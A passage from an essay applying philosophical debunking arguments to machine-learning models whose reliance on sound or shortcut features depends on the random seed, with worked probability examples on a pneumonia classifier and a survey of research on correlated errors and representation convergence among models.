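Suppose the doctor at the new hospital has relied on her pneumonia software for a year. A research group then repeats the software's training with other seeds and reports that, of the resulting tied models, 60% rely on lung tissue and 40% on the scanner mark. Nobody has tested which of the two her model relies on. The report seems to give her a reason to put less trust in the software's diagnosis of her next patient, even though it changes nothing about that patient's lungs.

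Philosophers use the term "debunking argument" for arguments like this one, which give a reason to doubt a belief based on its origin, without trying to show that it is false. *Modal Security* (Clarke-Doane and Baras, 2019) distinguishes evidence that rebuts a belief, by suggesting that it is false, from evidence that undermines it, by removing its justification in some other way. The report about seeds can only undermine the diagnosis, while a second X-ray showing clear lungs would rebut it.

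### Cohen's choice of university

In 1961, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study because, he recalls in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, leaving Montreal for Europe seemed more exciting than leaving it for Massachusetts. Oxford philosophers cared a great deal about the distinction between analytic truths, which are true because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which depend on more than that. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. O. Quine, denied that there are any analytic truths. Cohen worked through Quine's arguments in his second year and decided they were not good. But most people of his generation who had studied at Harvard agreed with Quine.

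Cohen concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford. This disturbed him, because having studied at Oxford is no evidence for the distinction. He had reasons for his view, but the Harvard students had reasons for theirs, and he couldn't honestly say that his were better. On Cohen's principle, you lack good reason to hold a view over a rival if you can't justifiably think that your grounds are better than the other side's. The principle doesn't count against someone who was raised to believe that the earth is round. He might have believed that it was flat if his parents had taught him so, but his actual grounds are overwhelming.

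One reply is that people usually know a deeper case for the view they grew up with than for its rivals. Cohen answers that people on the other side know an equally deep case for theirs. The reply is even weaker for the hospital's models, since every run used the same images and labels.

Cohen was not sure that his argument was sound, and Boot calls it fallacious in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, an essay with the same title as Cohen's. One natural objection is that a belief's cause is separate from the reasons for it. Ronald Dworkin suggested that people whose upbringing led them to a well-supported belief can count that as luck. Vavova replies in *Irrelevant Influences* (2016) that how we came to believe something can be evidence that we made a mistake. If you learn that a hypnotist made you believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt that belief, even though hypnosis has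 nothing to do with Maine.

### Three versions of the argument

The best-known debunking arguments concern morality. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection has strongly shaped what people value, for instance by favouring those who cared for their children. If some moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks, and selection had nothing to do with them, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our values to match them. The alternative is that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the moral truth. Street considers this a poor scientific explanation, because caring for children helps to pass on genes whether or not it is morally right. She concludes that we should reject the idea of moral truths independent of what we value.

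Debunking arguments have roughly this form:

1. Someone believes that p because of a certain process.
2. That process is defective where p is concerned.
3. Anyone who learns of such a defect, and has no separate evidence for p, has a reason to doubt p.
4. So once this person learns how she came to believe that p, she has a reason to doubt it.

Philosophers have at least three defects in mind:

- The process could easily have led her to a different belief about p.
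- It would have led her to the same belief even if p had been false.
- The truth of p plays no part in explaining why she believes it.

A belief can have one of these defects without the others. Cohen could easily have gone to Harvard and believed the opposite. But Clarke-Doane and Baras point out that debunkers often describe evolution as bound to produce some of our moral beliefs. Such beliefs could not easily have been different, but their truth may play no part in explaining why we hold them.

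Philosophers developed these arguments for human beliefs, so applying them to random seeds is a reconstruction.

### Modal security

Clarke-Doane and Baras examine and defend Modal Security, a principle that would defeat many debunking arguments. According to this principle, evidence undermines a belief only if it gives a reason to doubt that the belief is safe or that it is sensitive. A belief is sensitive if the person, using the same method, would not have held it had it been false.

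They argue that evolution passes this test. The most basic moral truths, about which non-moral facts make an act wrong, are necessary if they are true at all, so they could not easily have been different. If evolution was bound to give us our beliefs about them, those beliefs could not easily have been different either, so learning about evolution gives us no reason to think the beliefs unsafe. Many everyday moral beliefs are also sensitive. If Hitler had not been wicked, he would have acted differently, and we would not have believed he was wicked. It is hard to make sense of what we would have believed if the basic moral truths had been false, and Clarke-Doane and Baras argue that taking this question seriously would threaten many beliefs outside morality too.

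None of this helps the doctor. Whether her patient has pneumonia is not a necessary truth, and the hospital could easily have used another seed. Her case is closer to an example that Clarke-Doane and Baras use to motivate their principle. In it, someone learns that she took a pill that unpredictably produces either a belief or its opposite. That person should doubt her belief because she could easily have ended up with the opposite one.

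The doctor has a reason for doubt whether or not her belief-forming method is the installed network, which no longer depends on the seed. Under Modal Security, it matters only whether she has a reason to doubt that her belief is safe, and she doesn't know which network she is using. Given the report, there is a 40% chance that it is a mark model, in which case her belief is unsafe even if we hold the network fixed.

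She has this reason even if her software is in fact a tissue model. Clarke-Doane and Baras discuss a student, Morris, who loses confidence in his moral beliefs after reading a book that debunks them. If the book's author claims that his beliefs are unsafe or insensitive, that testimony can undermine them even if it is wrong, because misleading evidence is still evidence.

Clarke-Doane and Baras follow Timothy Williamson in holding that a belief is safe only if the method behind it also avoids error on similar questions. Their example is a bad set of rules for calculating tips that happens to give the right answer for 20% of $9.98. Someone who uses those rules could not easily have been wrong about that bill, but her belief is unsafe because the rules would have given wrong answers for other bills. Similarly, if a patient's image shows both diseased tissue and the mark, models of both kinds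 will ordinarily report pneumonia, so the diagnosis could not easily have been different. The mark model's correct diagnosis is still unsafe, because the model would misdiagnose other patients.

### How much doubt is reasonable?

Vavova describes an experiment in which you watch a video, read some data on pet therapy and become convinced that it helps sick elderly people. The experimenters then write to say that half of the participants saw hidden images that primed them to misread the data, but they can't tell you which half you were in. It would be a mistake to reason that pet therapy works, you believe it works, and so you luckily escaped the priming. The experimenters can reasonably dismiss the possibility that they were primed themselves, because they have no reason to think anyone primed them.

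Vavova's explanation is that an error can be possible without being probable. The experimenter knows only that she might have been primed, much as she knows that she might have been adopted, whereas you have learned that there is an even chance that you were primed. Vavova proposes that if you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about something, you should revise your confidence accordingly, as far as you can. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or on the evidence and arguments for it.

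By this standard, the mere fact that training could have selected another model gives little reason for doubt. If all the research group's runs had produced tissue models, the hospital would still have received one model out of many, but the doctor could ignore the seed. She is in the pet-therapy participant's position because the group found that 40% of the models rely on the mark.

How far her confidence should fall depends on the patient. Suppose that 20% of patients X-rayed at the new hospital have pneumonia, that the mark is unrelated to disease there, and that a tissue model is right about 94% of sick patients and 94% of healthy ones. A mark model reports pneumonia if and only if it detects the mark.

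Among 1,000 patients whose images have the mark, 200 are ill. A tissue model would report pneumonia in 188 of them and in 48 of the 800 healthy patients, so about 80% of its positive reports would be correct. A mark model would report pneumonia in all 1,000, and only 20% of its reports would be correct. For a doctor who doesn't know which kind she has, the probability that a patient with a positive report is ill is

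(0.6 × 188 + 0.4 × 200) / (0.6 × 236 + 0.4 × 1,000) = 192.8 / 541.6, or about 36%.

The table gives the probability of pneumonia for all four combinations of image and report.

| Image | Model's report | If she knows it is a tissue model | If there is a 40% chance of a mark model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | Pneumonia | 80% | 36% |
| Mark | No pneumonia | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| No mark | Pneumonia | 80% | 80% |
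| No mark | No pneumonia | 1.6% | 10% |

The doubt can lower the doctor's confidence about a patient even when tissue models and mark models agree about that patient. Both report pneumonia in a sick patient with the mark, but the doctor can't tell this patient from a healthy one with the mark, so her confidence should drop from 80% to 36%. The models disagree about a sick patient without the mark, but a report of pneumonia in this patient shows that the software isn't a mark model, so her confidence should stay at 80%.

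The doctor's reasoning isn't circular in the way that Vavova rules out in the pet-therapy case, because she doesn't assume that her patient is ill in order to show that the software is sound. She only needs to know what a mark model would have reported. In practice, a doctor seldom knows what the shortcut is, and without knowing it she can't tell which reports to trust.

At the first hospital, the two kinds of model always agree, so learning about the seeds gives a doctor no reason to doubt a diagnosis as long as the tissue and the mark continue to match.

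### Sensitivity and explanation

Sensitivity is simpler to apply than safety to the tissue model's own belief, if it has one. If the patient had been healthy, her lungs would have been clear and the model would ordinarily have reported no pneumonia. Her health had no influence on the seed, so in the nearest situation in which she is healthy, the hospital still uses the same network. We therefore need not decide whether the method is the network or the training procedure.

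The developer's belief that the model relies on lung tissue is insensitive. If the model had relied on the mark instead, it would have had the same validation score, so the developer would still have believed that it relied on lung tissue.

Some philosophers think Modal Security is incomplete. Clarke-Doane and Baras attribute a rival view to Korman and Locke and to Faraci. On this view, learning that no explanatory connection links a belief to the corresponding fact undermines the belief, even if it is perfectly safe and sensitive. *Debunking Epistemic Achievement and Undermining Defeat* (2022) rejects Modal Security for a different reason. It argues that if knowledge is an achievement that comes from a believer's intellectual virtues, new information can undermine a belief without giving any reason to doubt its safety or sensitivity.

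An explanatory connection between the disease and the model's output is too weak a requirement to exclude shortcuts. The tissue model has such a connection, because the disease changes the patient's lungs, the lungs change the image, and the image determines the output. But a mark model can have one too. Suppose the first hospital sends its sickest patients to the scanner that leaves the mark. Then a patient's pneumonia is part of the reason her image has the mark, and so part of the reason the model reports pneumonia. The model would still misdiagnose her at a hospital that assigns patients to scanners differently.

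It is also too weak for the developer's belief. The installed model scored 95% by relying on lung tissue, and the developer trusts it because of that score. So the model's reliance on tissue helps explain why she believes it relies on tissue. But it doesn't explain why she believes this rather than the opposite, since a mark model would have convinced her just as well. Cohen's complaint is similar. His reasons explained why he had a view about analytic truths, but only his choice of university explained why his view differed from the one at Harvard.

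| Question about the belief | Tissue model: "This patient has pneumonia" | Developer: "The model relies on lung tissue" |
|---|---|---|
| Could it easily have been wrong? | Not if the network is the method | Yes |
| Would it have been the same if false? | No | Yes |
| Does its truth help to explain it? | Yes | Yes, but not why she believes this rather than the opposite |

Trusting a model unreflectively is no better. A hospital manager may assume that a model for detecting pneumonia examines the lungs, and later realise that she has no reason to think so. Clarke-Doane and Baras consider a similar case as a possible counterexample to their principle, in which a student notices that she has no reason for one of her moral beliefs. They answer that believing things for no reason is a very unsafe way to form beliefs, so noticing that she has done this gives her a reason to doubt that her belief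 is safe.

### Would a better way of breaking ties help?

As with Setiya's demand, selection for accuracy explains why the installed model is right about patients like those in the validation set, but not why it is right about a sick patient without the mark.

A stress test could fill this gap. If the hospital keeps a model because it passes a test that models relying on the mark fail, the hospital would have chosen differently had the model relied on the mark. A preference for simple models answers the debunking argument only if simple features tend to be sound.

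Even an imperfect test, like the one described earlier, helps considerably. If 93% of the models that pass it rely on tissue, the probability that a patient with the mark and a report of pneumonia is ill rises from 36% to about 65%. It would be 80% if the doctor were certain that the model relied on tissue.

Each such test deals with only one shortcut. If selected models that rely on diseased tissue still perform as well as those that rely on chest drains, the argument applies again to patients who have one but not the other.

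### Does the argument prove too much?

Every belief has some causes that don't bear on its truth. If all such causes were reasons for doubt, we could hardly believe anything. Cohen notes that his argument threatens political and religious convictions, technical views in philosophy and even opinions about how good a play was, and that giving them all up would be drastic.

Vavova avoids this result by requiring positive evidence of error. She contrasts her principle with a stronger one, which says we should lose confidence unless we have independent reason to think we are not mistaken. According to Vavova, Roger White and Adam Elga consider only principles of the stronger kind. White is suspicious of them because nobody has independent evidence that all her faculties are reliable. Vavova's principle avoids this problem because it applies only when we can set aside the belief in question and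 still have something left to reason with.

The choice between these principles matters for a hospital that trained only one model and never studied other seeds. Under the stronger principle, the hospital should distrust the model until a test shows it is sound, whereas under Vavova's it needs some evidence of a problem before distrusting it. Published experiments in which changing the seed changed how models behaved on stress tests are such evidence, though they don't establish how often the hospital's own training would go wrong.

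Vavova points out that evidence about a belief's origin can be evidence that the belief is false, even if it isn't evidence of irrationality. This matters because permissivists, who hold that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response, might accept that training could easily have gone differently but deny that either outcome would have been a mistake. Perhaps the hospital's images supported a rule about tissue and a rule about marks equally well, so that neither model learned irrationally. But a patient either has pneumonia or doesn't, and the mark model would be wrong about many patients at the new hospital even if it had made the best possible use of its training images.

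Independent evidence can also remove the doubt. Vavova imagines that Quine was so charismatic that his students believed whatever he said, while Oxford's A. J. Ayer was a bore. Cohen could then reasonably have thought himself lucky to have gone to Oxford, because his reason for thinking so wouldn't depend on his view about analytic truths. Evidence that the hospital's learning rate favours tissue models would remove its doubt in the same way.

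### Counterparts that can be trained

White has argued that worries like Cohen's are really about disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be troubled that equally able people with the same evidence reached the opposite conclusion. Vavova reports that White considers a version in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any it did have would reject the distinction. White grants that this would undermine Cohen's belief and suggests that the worry is still about disagreement. Andreas Mogensen, who also defends the disagreement view, calls such disagreement "arbitrarily absent". It can be evidence of error even though nobody actually disagrees, because only an accident has prevented the disagreement.

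The hospital's case fits this description well. Suppose it trained a hundred models and deleted all but one to save space. Deleting the other ninety-nine would end their disagreement with the installed model, but it couldn't make that model's diagnoses more trustworthy. If the hospital had never trained the other models, their disagreement would be missing for an equally arbitrary reason.

Cohen could not find out what he would have believed if he had gone to Harvard. At best, he could ask people who had gone there, but they differed from him in many other ways. A hospital, however, can train another model on the same images with a new seed and give it the same X-ray. If the two models disagree, at least one is wrong about this patient, and the hospital can look for the feature they treat differently.

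There can also be reason for doubt when nobody disagrees. Vavova points out that a dictator might brainwash everyone into the same belief, and that evolution might have biased all human beings in the same way. If we learned that either had happened, we would have reason for doubt. Likewise, if a hospital found that every seed led to the same shortcut, its models would all agree, but it would have more reason for doubt than if only 40% of the seeds did.

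Disagreement also does not always show that both sides should lose confidence. Before testing, the hospital has no independent reason to prefer either of two tied models. If one then passes a stress test that the other fails, the hospital has such a reason, much as someone who was taught that the earth is round has an independent reason to believe it after seeing the evidence.

### Who has the reason for doubt?

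The doctor and the developer learn of the research group's report, but the classifier can't, because an ordinary image classifier receives only pixels. No fact about its training can therefore become part of its evidence. Clarke-Doane and Baras treat a defeater, something that takes away a belief's justification, as a reason that the believer has. On that view, if the tissue model has a belief about the patient, nothing undermines that belief, because the model has no reason to doubt it.

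The doctor is in a different position from the classifier, even when she believes the same thing. The classifier's answer may come from a sound feature and be safe, while she should be only 36% confident in it until somebody tests the model. If knowledge requires a belief that one's evidence does not undermine, the model could know that the patient is ill while the doctor, who got her belief from the model, does not. She may have known it too before she read the report, then lost that knowledge because of the new evidence, even though the evidence is accurate. A stress test could restore it.

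A language model that reads X-rays could also read the research group's report. If it has beliefs, it would be in the same position as the participant in the pet-therapy experiment. It could not reassure itself by looking at the X-ray again and reaching the same diagnosis. But it could set its diagnoses aside and use probability to work out that it has a 40% chance of relying on the mark.

This works only if the seed has left the rest of the model's reasoning intact. Vavova imagines a Cohen whose every belief rests on the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. If he set aside his belief in the distinction, he would have nothing left to judge it by, so her principle doesn't require him to revise it. A language model that suspected the seed of distorting all its reasoning would have the same problem, because it would have to assess that suspicion with the same weights. The hospital's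 engineers could still test the suspicion, since they don't depend on those weights to judge whether the model's answers are right.

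## Does agreement among independently trained models show that they use sound features?

The hospital's engineers can train more models and check whether they all give the same diagnosis. If five models trained with different seeds all predict pneumonia, the diagnosis doesn't seem to depend on which seed the hospital used. But their agreement doesn't show that they all rely on real signs of disease.

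### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group of judges voting on a yes-or-no question. Each judge is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. If the number of judges, n, is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where the sum runs over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. Suppose there are five judges and each is right 80% of the time. The probabilities that exactly three, four or five of them are right are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, so the majority is right about 94% of the time. A unanimous verdict is better still. All five are wrong together only 0.2⁵ of the time, or about once in 3,000 votes, so a unanimous verdict is right 99.9% of the time.

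As more judges join, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if p is above one half. If p is below one half, it approaches zero.

Judges are independent only if, once we know the right answer to a question, learning that one judge got it wrong does not make it more likely that another did too. Training models separately does not guarantee this, since two models that rely on the scanner mark will both miss pneumonia in a sick patient whose image lacks the mark. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) makes the general point that algorithms cannot be expected to vote independently when they use the same data and similar principles.

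Shared mistakes limit what a majority can achieve. Suppose the five judges all make the same mistake on 15% of questions and err independently on the others, where each is right 94% of the time. Each judge is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority is now right only about 85% of the time, and a thousand such judges could do no better. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar limit for models whose errors depend partly on a common factor, such as the difficulty of the question. If each model has accuracy α and the common factor gives their underlying scores a correlation of ρ, the majority's error rate cannot fall below

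Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 80% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about 12%, however many models vote.

### What five agreeing runs can show

The hospital doesn't know what its training pipeline tends to produce. Suppose it considers three possibilities equally likely: every run yields a tissue model, every run yields a mark model, or each run has a 60% chance of yielding a tissue model and a 40% chance of a mark model. It trains five models and gives them an image in which the tissue and the mark point to different answers. For simplicity, assume each model follows its own feature without error.

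All five models agree. If the pipeline always produces the same kind of model, agreement was certain. If it produces a mixture, the probability of agreement was only 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ = 0.088. By Bayes' rule, each possibility's new probability is proportional to its original probability times the probability of agreement under it. The mixture now has a probability of 0.088/(1 + 1 + 0.088), or about 4%, and the other two possibilities have about 48% each.

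| What the hospital learns | Always tissue | Always mark | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Five runs agree where tissue and mark match | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Five runs agree where tissue and mark conflict | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| The same, and their answer follows the tissue | 93% | 0% | 7% |
| Two runs disagree where tissue and mark conflict | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Agreement has almost ruled out the mixture, in which the seed determines which feature a model uses, but it hasn't changed the odds between a pipeline whose models always use the tissue and one whose models always use the mark. On images where the two features match, including every image at the first hospital, agreement isn't evidence against the mixture, because all three pipelines would have produced it.

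The fourth row shows that the models' answers can be much more informative than their agreement. But the hospital can use this information only if it knows which answer the tissue supports and which the mark supports. If nobody has noticed the mark, the engineers know only that the five models agree.

The example also shows why different seeds do not make the runs independent in the sense that Condorcet's jury theorem requires. The runs are independent given a particular pipeline, but the hospital doesn't know the pipeline, so it can use the result of one run to predict the next. Before training anything, it should give the first run a 53% chance of yielding a tissue model. If it then learns that the first run did yield one, it should raise the chance for the second run to 85%.

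### Using disagreement to estimate error

Agreement between runs gives some information about accuracy. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different seeds and counted how often they disagreed on new images. Two networks with an error rate of e can disagree on up to 2e of the images, but the measured disagreement was close to e. In one experiment with 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, the average error on small photographs was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7%. A developer could therefore train a model twice and use the disagreement rate to estimate its error without knowing the right answers.

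Jiang and colleagues prove that the rate at which two runs disagree equals their error rate, on average over seeds, if the runs are calibrated as a group. Calibrated here means that an answer chosen by a given share of the runs is right that share of the time. For example, if 80% of runs answer yes on each of 100 images and the group is calibrated, yes is the correct answer for 80 of them. Two random runs disagree on an image with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. A random run on average misclassifies 20% of the 80 yeses and 80% of the 20 noes, which also makes 32 errors in 100 images.

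The two kinds of model at the new hospital show when this method works. A model drawn from the 60/40 mixture is wrong about 22% of patients there. If models of the same kind always agree and the two kinds err independently, two randomly chosen models also disagree about 22% of the time, so disagreement gives an accurate estimate of error. But if every run had produced a mark model, the models would never disagree, and the method would estimate an error rate of zero when the true rate was 45%. A hundred mark models would be very badly calibrated as a group, because they would agree about every patient and be wrong about nearly half of them.

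Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. To know that disagreement equals error on new data, a developer must know that the runs are calibrated on those data. Checking this requires the right answers, and a developer who has those can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the final version of their paper, but suggest that developers may be able to assume calibration for data like the training data.

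Kirsch and Gal also show that calibration can't be assumed. They trained 25 networks on one collection of photographs and tested them on held-back photographs and on a second collection. On both test sets, calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on the second collection. Error still rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, so the pattern may be useful even though calibration doesn't fully explain it.

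*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data that also indicates when the estimate may be unreliable. Researchers already knew that when many models' accuracy on new data is plotted against their accuracy on familiar data, the points often lie close to a straight line. Baek and colleagues found that plotting agreement between pairs of neural networks in the same way usually gives nearly the same line. Since measuring agreement requires no correct answers, a developer can fit the line to agreement and use it to convert a model's known accuracy on familiar data into an estimate for the new data.

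One test used a newer set of photographs collected to match ImageNet. After a transformation that stretches percentages near 0 and 100, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. For a model that is 80% accurate on the original photographs, the agreement line predicts 71% accuracy on the new ones, while the line fitted to actual accuracy predicts 69%.

The method did less well on images of cancer tissue. Models with the same accuracy on familiar images varied widely on the new ones, and the points hardly formed a line. The fit (R², which is 1 for a perfect line) was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement. The accuracy estimates were off by about 5.5 percentage points on average, although the other methods tested did worse. A developer could have seen from the agreement alone that there was no line, so she would have been warned in a situation where seed luck matters.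 But if the models all rely on one shortcut, they may still agree on the new data while their accuracy collapses, and she would get no warning.

### Shared errors among language models

Language models often make the same mistakes, even though models from different companies differ in training data and design as well as seed. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on a multiple-choice exam with three wrong options per question, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

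Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those with different makers and designs. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, because accurate models would then give the same correct answer and be marked wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reach a similar conclusion with a measure that, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement. It compares the observed agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

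similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each 90% accurate would agree 82% of the time if their errors were independent (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agree 91% of the time instead, their similarity is the extra agreement divided by the most extra agreement possible, or 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each option. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

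Another way to express shared errors is to ask how many independent judges a panel is worth. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ).

The effective number of independent judges is n when ρ is 0, and 1 when ρ is 1. It approaches 1/ρ as the panel grows, so a panel of judges with a correlation of 0.39 is never equivalent to more than 2.6 independent judges.

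In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. Unanimous independent judges with the same individual accuracy, about 68%, would have been right 99.99% of the time. However, the "right" answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, and Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs they disagreed on, so some of the errors may be reasonable minority opinions.

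Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly errors correlate among models that judge which of two responses is better, including recent frontier models.

| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
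| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 frontier models and 5 small open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three frontier models in the third row were each 91% to 93% accurate, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. More accurate judges are still better. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number of judges doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be. The three models' majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel, even though the mixed panel had more than twice as many effective judges.

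Changing only the seed adds even less independence than changing the model. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned two judges from the same model with different seeds, and their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge raised the panel's effective number of judges by only 0.11.

Voting can still improve accuracy when models share some of their errors. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three methods for classifying speakers at council meetings each made 24% to 30% of their errors on cases the other two got right, and their majority vote was more accurate than any one of them. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement among different language models can be a better guide to correct reasoning than a model trained to check each step. But it also describes a "shared-error floor", the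 share of questions on which all the models give the same wrong answer, and no measure of agreement can detect those errors.

That floor can be high in specialised subjects. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was less accurate (84.3%) than the best single model (90.5%). At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

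These studies compare the models' answers without examining the features behind them. They show that models often err together because of something they have in common, whether that is shared text, similar training methods or the wording of a question. The same causes could also make models agree when they are right, so even correct agreement is weak evidence that each model has separately found a sound feature.

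### Do networks converge on the same representations?

Researchers can also compare the representations inside networks. A representation is the long list of numbers that a network computes from an input before producing an answer. Two networks' lists can't be compared number by number, because their units have no common order, but researchers can check whether inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other. For example, if three of the five X-rays closest to a given X-ray in one network are also among the five closest in the other, the networks' neighbours overlap by 60% for that image.

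In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that, under this hypothesis, images and text are like projections of a single underlying reality, and networks trained on either become more alike as they improve because both are approximating the structure of that reality. If this is right, convergence would be evidence that networks find sound features, because a network trained on pictures and one trained on text would be unlikely to arrive at the same arrangement of concepts if neither reflected the world.

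Researchers disagree about how much models converge. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, offers an "Aristotelian" alternative. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises their argument that similarity scores can rise with model size even if the models have no more in common, partly because larger models have more layers to compare. Gröger and colleagues therefore corrected each score for the similarity expected by chance. Most of the growth in overall similarity then disappeared. Larger models still agreed more about which inputs are neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours are.

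Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the trend when researchers apply it to the highest score over many layers. They conclude that overall convergence is still an open question.

Researchers also disagree about what causes the similarity. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge towards. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared designs and shared statistics of the data. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with a similarity of 0.864 against 0.612 on a scale where 1 is identical. This counts against treating a high score as evidence of truth, since untrained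 models have learned nothing about the world. Similarity was greatest in the layers that process the input, and on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed.

Runs that differ only in their seed can also develop alike. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model with four seeds and mapped how its components responded to different kinds of token. The four maps were remarkably similar. Tokens that consist of spaces formed a prominent structure in the map they studied most closely. The researchers attribute the importance of these tokens partly to how their software splits text, so a shared feature may reflect how engineers prepared the data as well as how language works.

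*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic philosophical objection, which is that one can't infer a single underlying reality from converging representations. Without an independent account of what a representation is about, one can't rule out that the representations are similar because all the models learned the same spurious correlation.

The hospital's models could converge in this way. Two models that rely on the scanner mark would both place images with the mark close together, so each image would have many of the same neighbours in both models. Even two models whose representations contain both features could use different ones to reach a diagnosis. Agreement between image models and text models is more persuasive, because a model trained only on text was never trained on images with the scanner mark. But people write about what they photograph, so the two kinds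 of data can share human habits and omissions as well as facts about the world.

### When agreement rules out a rival explanation

Climate scientists face the same problem, because many research groups have built climate models whose predictions often agree. In 2011, the philosopher Wendy Parker concluded that this agreement alone usually isn't a good reason to believe a prediction, because the models share assumptions and gaps, and nobody chose them to cover the full range of scientific uncertainty. Someone who appeals to the agreement must also explain why these particular models would be unlikely to agree on something false. The predictions may still be right, and there may be other evidence for them.

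According to the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, a new method is usefully different from the old ones if its result can rule out a rival explanation of their agreement. When the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen jiggling in water in 1827, one explanation was that they were alive. Looking at more pollen would not have tested this, but Brown ruled it out by looking at dust from glass and minerals, which jiggled too.

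By this standard, training another model with a new seed tests whether the earlier agreement was due to chance, but not whether all the models rely on the mark, because if they did, the new model would agree too. To test that, the engineers need a model that could not have learned to use the mark, such as one trained on scans from a hospital whose scanners don't leave one.

Suppose this outside model follows the tissue on 90% of the images where tissue and mark conflict. The hospital's five models will agree with it on 90% of those images if the hospital's pipeline always produces tissue models, but on only 10% if it always produces mark models. After the five models have agreed with each other and with the outside model on one such image, the probability is 84% that the pipeline always produces tissue models, 9% that it always produces mark models and 7% that it produces a mixture. After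 three such images, these probabilities are about 93%, 0.1% and 7%, assuming that the outside model's errors are independent. Nearly all of that 7% is the possibility that a mixed pipeline happened to produce five tissue models, which would still be sound.

The engineers can make this comparison without knowing the patients' true diagnoses or that the mark exists. They can give both groups of models a varied set of images and examine those on which the groups disagree. Agreement is informative only if the features conflict in some of the images, so images from the first hospital are unsuitable.

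| What differs between the models | What agreement on conflicting images counts against | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The seed | Luck in the draw | Any shortcut in the shared training images |
| The seed and the network's design | A shortcut that only one design favours | Any shortcut that both designs learn easily |
| The hospital that supplied the training images | A mark found at only one hospital | A shortcut common to both hospitals, such as chest drains |
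| The kind of evidence, such as X-rays and laboratory tests | A shortcut found only in X-rays | An error that affects both kinds of evidence |

Five runs will usually expose a 60/40 mixture, but they will usually miss a rare bad seed. If only 5% of seeds produced a mark model, all five runs would produce tissue models 77% of the time. Engineers would need about 60 runs to reduce the chance of missing the problem to 5%.

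## Can developers know that a deployed model uses sound features?

The hospital's engineers can learn about their pipeline by training more models, but they have to vouch for the one model that the hospital uses. Suppose they know that 60% of their runs produce tissue models and 40% produce mark models, but nobody has tested which kind they deployed. To find out, they need evidence that would probably look different if the model relied on the mark.

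### How much a test result is worth

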